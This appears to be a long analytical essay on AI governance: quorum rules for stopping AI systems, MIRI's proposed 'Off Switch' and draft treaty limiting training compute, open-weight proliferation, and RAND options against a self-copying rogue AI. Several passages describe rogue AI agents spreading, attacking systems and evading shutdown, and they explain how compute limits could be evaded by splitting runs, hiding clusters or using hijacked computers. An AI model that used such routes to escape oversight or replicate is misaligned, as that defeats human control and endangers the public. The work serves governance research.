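A rival state is the most reliable check on a government that wants to use AI to seize power, because the rival has every reason to refuse approval. It also has every reason to refuse when a model would merely help the other country's economy, so whether it belongs in the quorum depends on the decision. Requiring China to approve every American customer's licence would make little sense, but it might make sense to require both countries' approval for a training run that each feared the other would use to gain a decisive military advantage.

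A government may be able to force every holder on its territory to sign or to refuse, so counting seats is not enough to prevent one government from taking control. If a system needs signatures from *m* of *n* holders to run, a government that controls *m* of them can start it alone, and one that controls *n* − *m* + 1 can stop it. A 3-of-5 rule prevents both as long as no government controls more than two holders. Under a 4-of-5 rule, two holders can stop the system, so no government can safely control more than one.

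Suppose the United States and China each held two seats under a 3-of-5 rule, and a neutral country held the fifth. Neither power could run or stop the system alone. Whenever they disagreed, the neutral country would decide, so both would put heavy pressure on it. They could avoid this by requiring at least one signature from each side, but then either side could stop the system by withholding both of its signatures.

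Each extra member also takes time to consult, and OpenAI's agents were sharing credentials for Hugging Face before five governments could have started a meeting. In an emergency, it is better to let one responsible person stop the system at once and let the quorum decide whether to restart it. The people deciding on a restart have time to examine the evidence, and they may face commercial or political pressure to move too soon. A quorum could also decide on rule changes and very large training runs, where a few days' delay does little harm compared with what one party acting alone could do.

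## Plans for a worldwide halt, and the copies no switch reaches

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, wants governments to be able to stop the development of advanced AI worldwide. Its researchers believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with today's methods.

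Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, split MIRI's plan into two steps. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the technology, laws and institutions needed to halt AI development on demand, and could decide later whether to use it. Barnett and Scher want a halt, possibly for decades, but argue that people who disagree should still want the option.

Barnett and Scher compare this plan with an American government project to build superintelligence first, today's light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects. They estimate that the risk of losing control is low under their plan, medium in the standoff, and high under the American project or light regulation. They admit that an Off Switch would be difficult to build and is not a complete strategy.

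They also think it should be uncontroversial that humanity ought to be able to stop AI development if it chooses to. But to stop every large training run, governments would need to know where the chips are and what they are being used for long before anyone ordered a halt. Building the switch would therefore involve much of the intrusion, even if nobody ever used it.

### What governments would have to build

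Barnett and colleagues list three activities that governments might need to restrict: training, inference (running a model) and post-training (further training of a finished model). If nobody has built a dangerous model yet, limits on training may be enough. Once one exists, governments also have to control who runs it. This is more intrusive because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it.

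The paper grades 35 measures by technological readiness and gives no dates. "High" means there is no technological obstacle, "medium" means significant work remains, and "low" means there is no working prototype. The table shows some of the grades.

| Task | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the chips | Track shipments, inspect data centres | Gather chips into declared data centres | Use secure hardware to report a chip's location |
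| Control chip production | Watch for new factories, shut factories down | Restrict equipment and materials | Check that new chips contain the required controls |
| Control how people use chips | Set limits on training, restrict work at the data centre | Make chips that can only run inference | Put controls in the chip, monitor personal computers |
| Keep models from spreading | Limit open releases | Protect weights from theft | Make models that run only on certain hardware |

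Most measures that inspectors and customs officers could carry out are ready, but few of those that depend on the chip itself are. Ansari is more hopeful about locating chips, but he was rating software, which is easier to produce and to fool. The grades cover only technology, so tracking the activities of important AI researchers rates "high" even though many countries would find it hard to accept.

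Barnett and colleagues also describe a plan to stop making AI chips, which would avoid the need for most of the technology that isn't ready. Advanced chips come from a few dozen expensive and fragile factories, and rival countries could confirm that a factory was idle from satellite images and its electricity use. The plan wouldn't affect existing chips, so it would achieve less the longer governments waited.

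For emergencies, the paper suggests tracing a rogue AI system to its hardware, perhaps through its internet address, but warns that this might be effectively impossible. Cloud companies, banks and online job sites could check customers' identities to make it harder for the system to rent computers or earn money. Stock markets and power grids could have automatic cut-outs to limit the damage.

### MIRI's draft treaty

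In Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's researchers turn the plan into a draft treaty. It would regulate training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they use:

- above 10²⁴ operations, training would be illegal;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴, it would need approval and monitoring;
- below 10²², anyone could train a model freely.

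DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, so the treaty would ban new models of that size. California's SB 1047 would have started regulating models at a hundred times the treaty's compute limit.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, which could add others. The council would act only by consensus, and each member could veto decisions by the treaty's technical body. The head of that body could change the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

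Each monitored training run would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, which amounts to a 2-of-2 quorum. The technical body could also pause a run that showed worrying abilities.

The council decides by consensus, so the halt would continue if the two countries disagreed about whether superintelligence had become safe to build. This is cautious, but it would also let either country hold back the other's AI industry for as long as both stayed in the treaty.

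Within 120 days, each member would have to move every chip cluster more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s into a declared data centre. It would update its register of these chips at least every 90 days. Each cluster might have to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport so that inspectors could reach it. Governments could also check on each other through satellites, electricity records, whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and short-notice inspections.

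The limit of 16 chips makes secret training very slow. An H100 can do up to 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so 16 of them would reach the monitoring threshold in:

10²² ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 632,000 seconds, or about a week.

Reaching the 10²⁴ limit would take a hundred times as long, or about two years at the chip's full speed. Real training rarely runs that fast, and at half speed it would take four years.

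Countries outside the treaty could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. In a forum post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that members could ban imports of these countries' AI services, while offering supervised computing power to those that joined. If any country moved towards superintelligence, members could escalate from sanctions to cyber operations, and then to seizing, disabling or destroying its hardware. A country that wanted to leave the treaty would have to help neutralise its large clusters over 12 months, and it would face the same measures if it then moved towards superintelligence.

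These threats are fairly believable against a small country that depends on imported chips, but much less so against the two countries that would run the treaty, because attacking a nuclear power's data centres could start a war.

### Two other designs for a pause

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes chips that count their operations and stop when a training run reaches its authorised total. A company could try to evade a limit of 10²⁴ operations by splitting a run of 10²⁵ into ten jobs, each starting from the weights that the last one produced. To prevent this, the chips would attach a digital receipt to their results, recording all the computation used to produce them. The second job would then start with 10²⁴ operations already counted towards its limit.

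These receipts would need something like the sealed guarantee processors that Petrie and colleagues propose, which are still several years away. A quicker measure would limit how many chips can exchange data at high speed. According to the paper, this could be ready in less than a year but may not work for long. Researchers at Google DeepMind have shown that large-scale training can work with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips.

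*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty run by a network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. The institutes would set a computing threshold and examine models above it during development, with access to their inner workings. The treaty would not ban training at any particular size, but if the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member countries would have to make sure that development paused.

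This would interfere less with harmless research than MIRI's ban, but it relies heavily on the tests. Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute as saying that its evaluations cannot currently certify that a system is safe. An institute might also be able to examine only models developed in its own country. Chinese officials would then have to trust an American institute's verdict on an American model, and vice versa.

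The proposal is also unclear about what happens when the tests are inconclusive, which may be most of the time. It says the institutes should be convinced that a model does *not* pose an unacceptable risk, but it requires a pause only if they determine that it *does*. A treaty would have to choose between these standards, and requiring a pause in cases of doubt would make the treaty much more like MIRI's plan.

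Nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. The international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review set their first thresholds anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range, and Scher and colleagues describe their own numbers as guesses.

### Cheating, cheaper training and the cost of waiting

A country that stopped alone might let its rivals catch up. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China also paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, someone else might catch up in a couple of years.

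The MIRI team replies that other countries would struggle to get the chips. American companies design most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. A coalition that included these countries and China could stop nearly everyone else from building large clusters.

This answer works well for countries outside the coalition but less well for its leading members, because the treaty would let them keep their existing chips so that people could continue using current AI. Suppose a member had a million H100s in declared data centres and expelled the inspectors. At 40% of full speed, the chips could complete a training run of 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the legal limit, in about 29 days. The other members would probably notice at once, but they would have only about a month to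 decide how to respond.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger. If its chips and factories were destroyed, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild, but the researchers chose a milder treaty that governments would be more likely to accept. Chips that need regularly renewed licences could be a compromise, because a country that broke the agreement would lose the signed licences that keep them running.

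A fixed limit would also weaken as programmers found more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, training that now takes 10²⁴ operations would take only 10²² after a little over four years. Sixteen unregistered chips could do that in about a week.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests that experts regularly lower the limit, based on tests of what models can do with a given amount of training. But a limit that kept falling would eventually require monitoring ordinary computers. To avoid this, Scher and colleagues would ban research into more powerful general AI and better ways to train it. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no other way to make the halt last.

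Scher and colleagues think the research ban could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors could interview them, and governments could pay them to do safer work. This seems much harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because a researcher can develop an idea in private and email it abroad. AI systems could also do some of the research. Scher and colleagues recognise that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control inference as well as training.

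Another objection is that the treaty would give a few governments enormous power to monitor data centres, approve training and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, since a private company might build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. They suggest that narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries could limit abuse.

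Their comparison is persuasive only if, without a treaty, superintelligence is likely to arrive soon and its makers can control it. MIRI's assessments are also inconsistent. Scher and colleagues think their agreement carries less risk of authoritarianism than the present course, but Barnett and Scher had rated the danger of a lasting bad regime as medium under both a halt and light regulation.

A long halt would also delay medicines and other benefits. Scher and colleagues accept this delay, but would let people keep using existing models and allow exceptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction is far too high to accept for faster progress.

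How much this argument should count depends on the size of the risk. If more advanced AI would save a million lives a year, a 20-year halt would lead to 20 million deaths that AI could have prevented. A halt that completely removed a risk of killing all 8 billion people would still save more lives than it lost if that risk was above 0.25%. If the halt removed only half the risk, the risk would have to be above 0.5%. People who accept MIRI's estimate should find the delay worthwhile on these assumptions, but those who think extinction is extremely unlikely, or that a halt would mainly help the least careful developers, should not.

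Barnett and Scher's idea of building the switch now and deciding later may also mean deciding too late. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so limits should come first. They offer a gradual route that starts with transparency and confidence-building, but concede that governments do not yet have the political will for the full treaty.

### Weights that anyone can download

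A halt on training would not remove the models that already exist. In November 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot publicly released the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was only a few months behind the best closed models available to the public. If that gap lasted, a government that switched off a closed model might soon find an equally capable one available for download.

Moonshot cannot take the model back. It could delete its own copy and ask websites to do the same, which would make new downloads harder. But an engineer in Leeds who had already saved the file could keep running it without any contact with Moonshot. An expiry date would not prevent this, because the weights are only numbers, and the engineer could replace any program that checked the date with one that didn't.

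A government has more options, but it can't recall the file either. It could make possession illegal and forbid cloud companies to run the model. Banks and hospitals would probably obey, but a criminal planning a cyberattack would have little reason to. The police could seize any computer they found with a copy on it, but they couldn't know how many copies remained.

The developer therefore has its best chance to reduce the danger before release. For example, it could leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data, although users can restore some of that knowledge by training a downloaded model further.

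MIRI's draft treaty accepts that people will keep using released weights. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above the treaty's training limit by mid-2025, many of them open. To prevent large improvements, the treaty would ban post-training these models with more than 10²³ operations. But anyone could post-train them with up to 10²² operations without permission, and removing a model's safeguards usually takes much less.

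Stolen weights are equally hard to recover, and the developer may not know that anyone has them. One defence is model locking, which would take one to five years to develop, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*. Chips would encrypt the weights during training, and only authorised chips could decrypt them, so a thief could not use a copy without the key. Model locking would not help if the developer misused the model or deliberately published it.

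### Last resorts against a rogue AI

The worst case would be a hostile AI system that had copied itself around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research organisation RAND, examines three ways to fight such a system if it threatened humanity's survival. It covers only global measures that the United States might be able to take alone and at short notice.

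The most extreme plan is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, creating electromagnetic pulses that could damage electronics on the ground. But a strong pulse would cover only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land.

A windowless metal building would weaken the pulse tenfold, so the pulse might destroy the power grid, with its long exposed cables, but leave many data-centre chips undamaged. People would lose the electricity and communications they needed to fight back, and another nuclear power might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

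Vermeer's next option is to shut down the internet, which would stop the AI system from spreading and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. He considers three methods:

- **Withdraw the routes.** The largest networks tell other networks where to send data. If they all stopped, most of the internet would become unreachable, but many of these companies are probably outside the United States.
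- **Turn off the root servers.** These sit at the top of the Domain Name System. Nine of the twelve organisations that run them are American. However, other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups might work for another day, and an AI system could use the numeric addresses directly.
- **Disconnect the cables.** Disabling the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and important undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private connections would still carry some of it.

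Any of these could disrupt banks, emergency services and factories. None would delete any copies of the AI system, and people would have to search for the copies without the internet.

The last option is to release another AI. "Digital vermin" would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power that the rogue system needed. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for copies and delete them. Vermeer thinks such tools are more likely to work than the other options, partly because the hunter could use whole data centres while its target had to steal computing power. But nobody has built one. Tight human control might make a hunter too weak to win, but without that control it might become a second rogue AI.

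Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that preventing such a crisis is therefore essential, and that countries should plan a joint response in advance. He deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres, so his findings do not mean that every response would fail. He expects these measures to be an important part of any strategy.

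Local measures require knowing where the system is and, if it is attacking someone, who or what is responsible. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who was behind the attack proved key to shaping the international response. A government that doesn't know who is responsible might blame a rival country and make cooperation impossible when it is most needed.

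Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from cases where it would be impossible. For the impossible cases, he recommends investing immediately in resilience so that an AI system has fewer ways to attack. This would also help against people who misuse downloaded models, since a hospital that has fixed the security flaws in its software is safer from both human and AI attackers.

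### What cutting off chips could still do

Compute revocation can limit how many copies of a model run at once, though it cannot delete a file. Suppose a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte. The file is then 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights would take at least 13 chips. Using 16 would be more practical, because 13 would leave little room for anything else.

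Such a group would cost about $500,000 at the 2025 price that Scher and colleagues give, and would be just small enough to escape registration under their treaty. If the owner compressed the weights to half a byte each, seven chips could hold them, though the model might become less capable. Governments are therefore unlikely to stop everyone who wants to run a single copy.

Running a model on a large scale is different. Suppose each group of 16 chips can support 50 agents:

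| Number of agents | Groups | Chips | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 16 | $500,000 |
| 700, about as many as attacked Hugging Face | 14 | 224 | $7 million |
| 1 million | 20,000 | 320,000 | $10 billion |

A criminal group might be able to hide 224 chips, or rent them from several companies under false names, but 320,000 would be almost impossible to hide because they would fill very large data centres and use as much electricity as a city. If governments knew where the big clusters were and could make their owners cut off a customer, they could prevent an open or stolen model from running at that scale.

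A rogue AI could try to use millions of hijacked personal computers instead. Most have far too little memory for a model of this size, so it would have to split each copy across many machines and wait for data to travel between them over home internet connections. Its agents would probably be slow, or it would have to switch to a smaller, less capable model. This protection will weaken as personal computers improve and developers make smaller models more capable.

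Cloud companies could act much sooner than any treaty could take effect, because they already know who pays for their largest clusters. But they would need to recognise the model among their customers' private work. A shared list of suspended customers would make it harder for those customers to move to another provider, though anyone wrongly suspended would need a way to get off the list.
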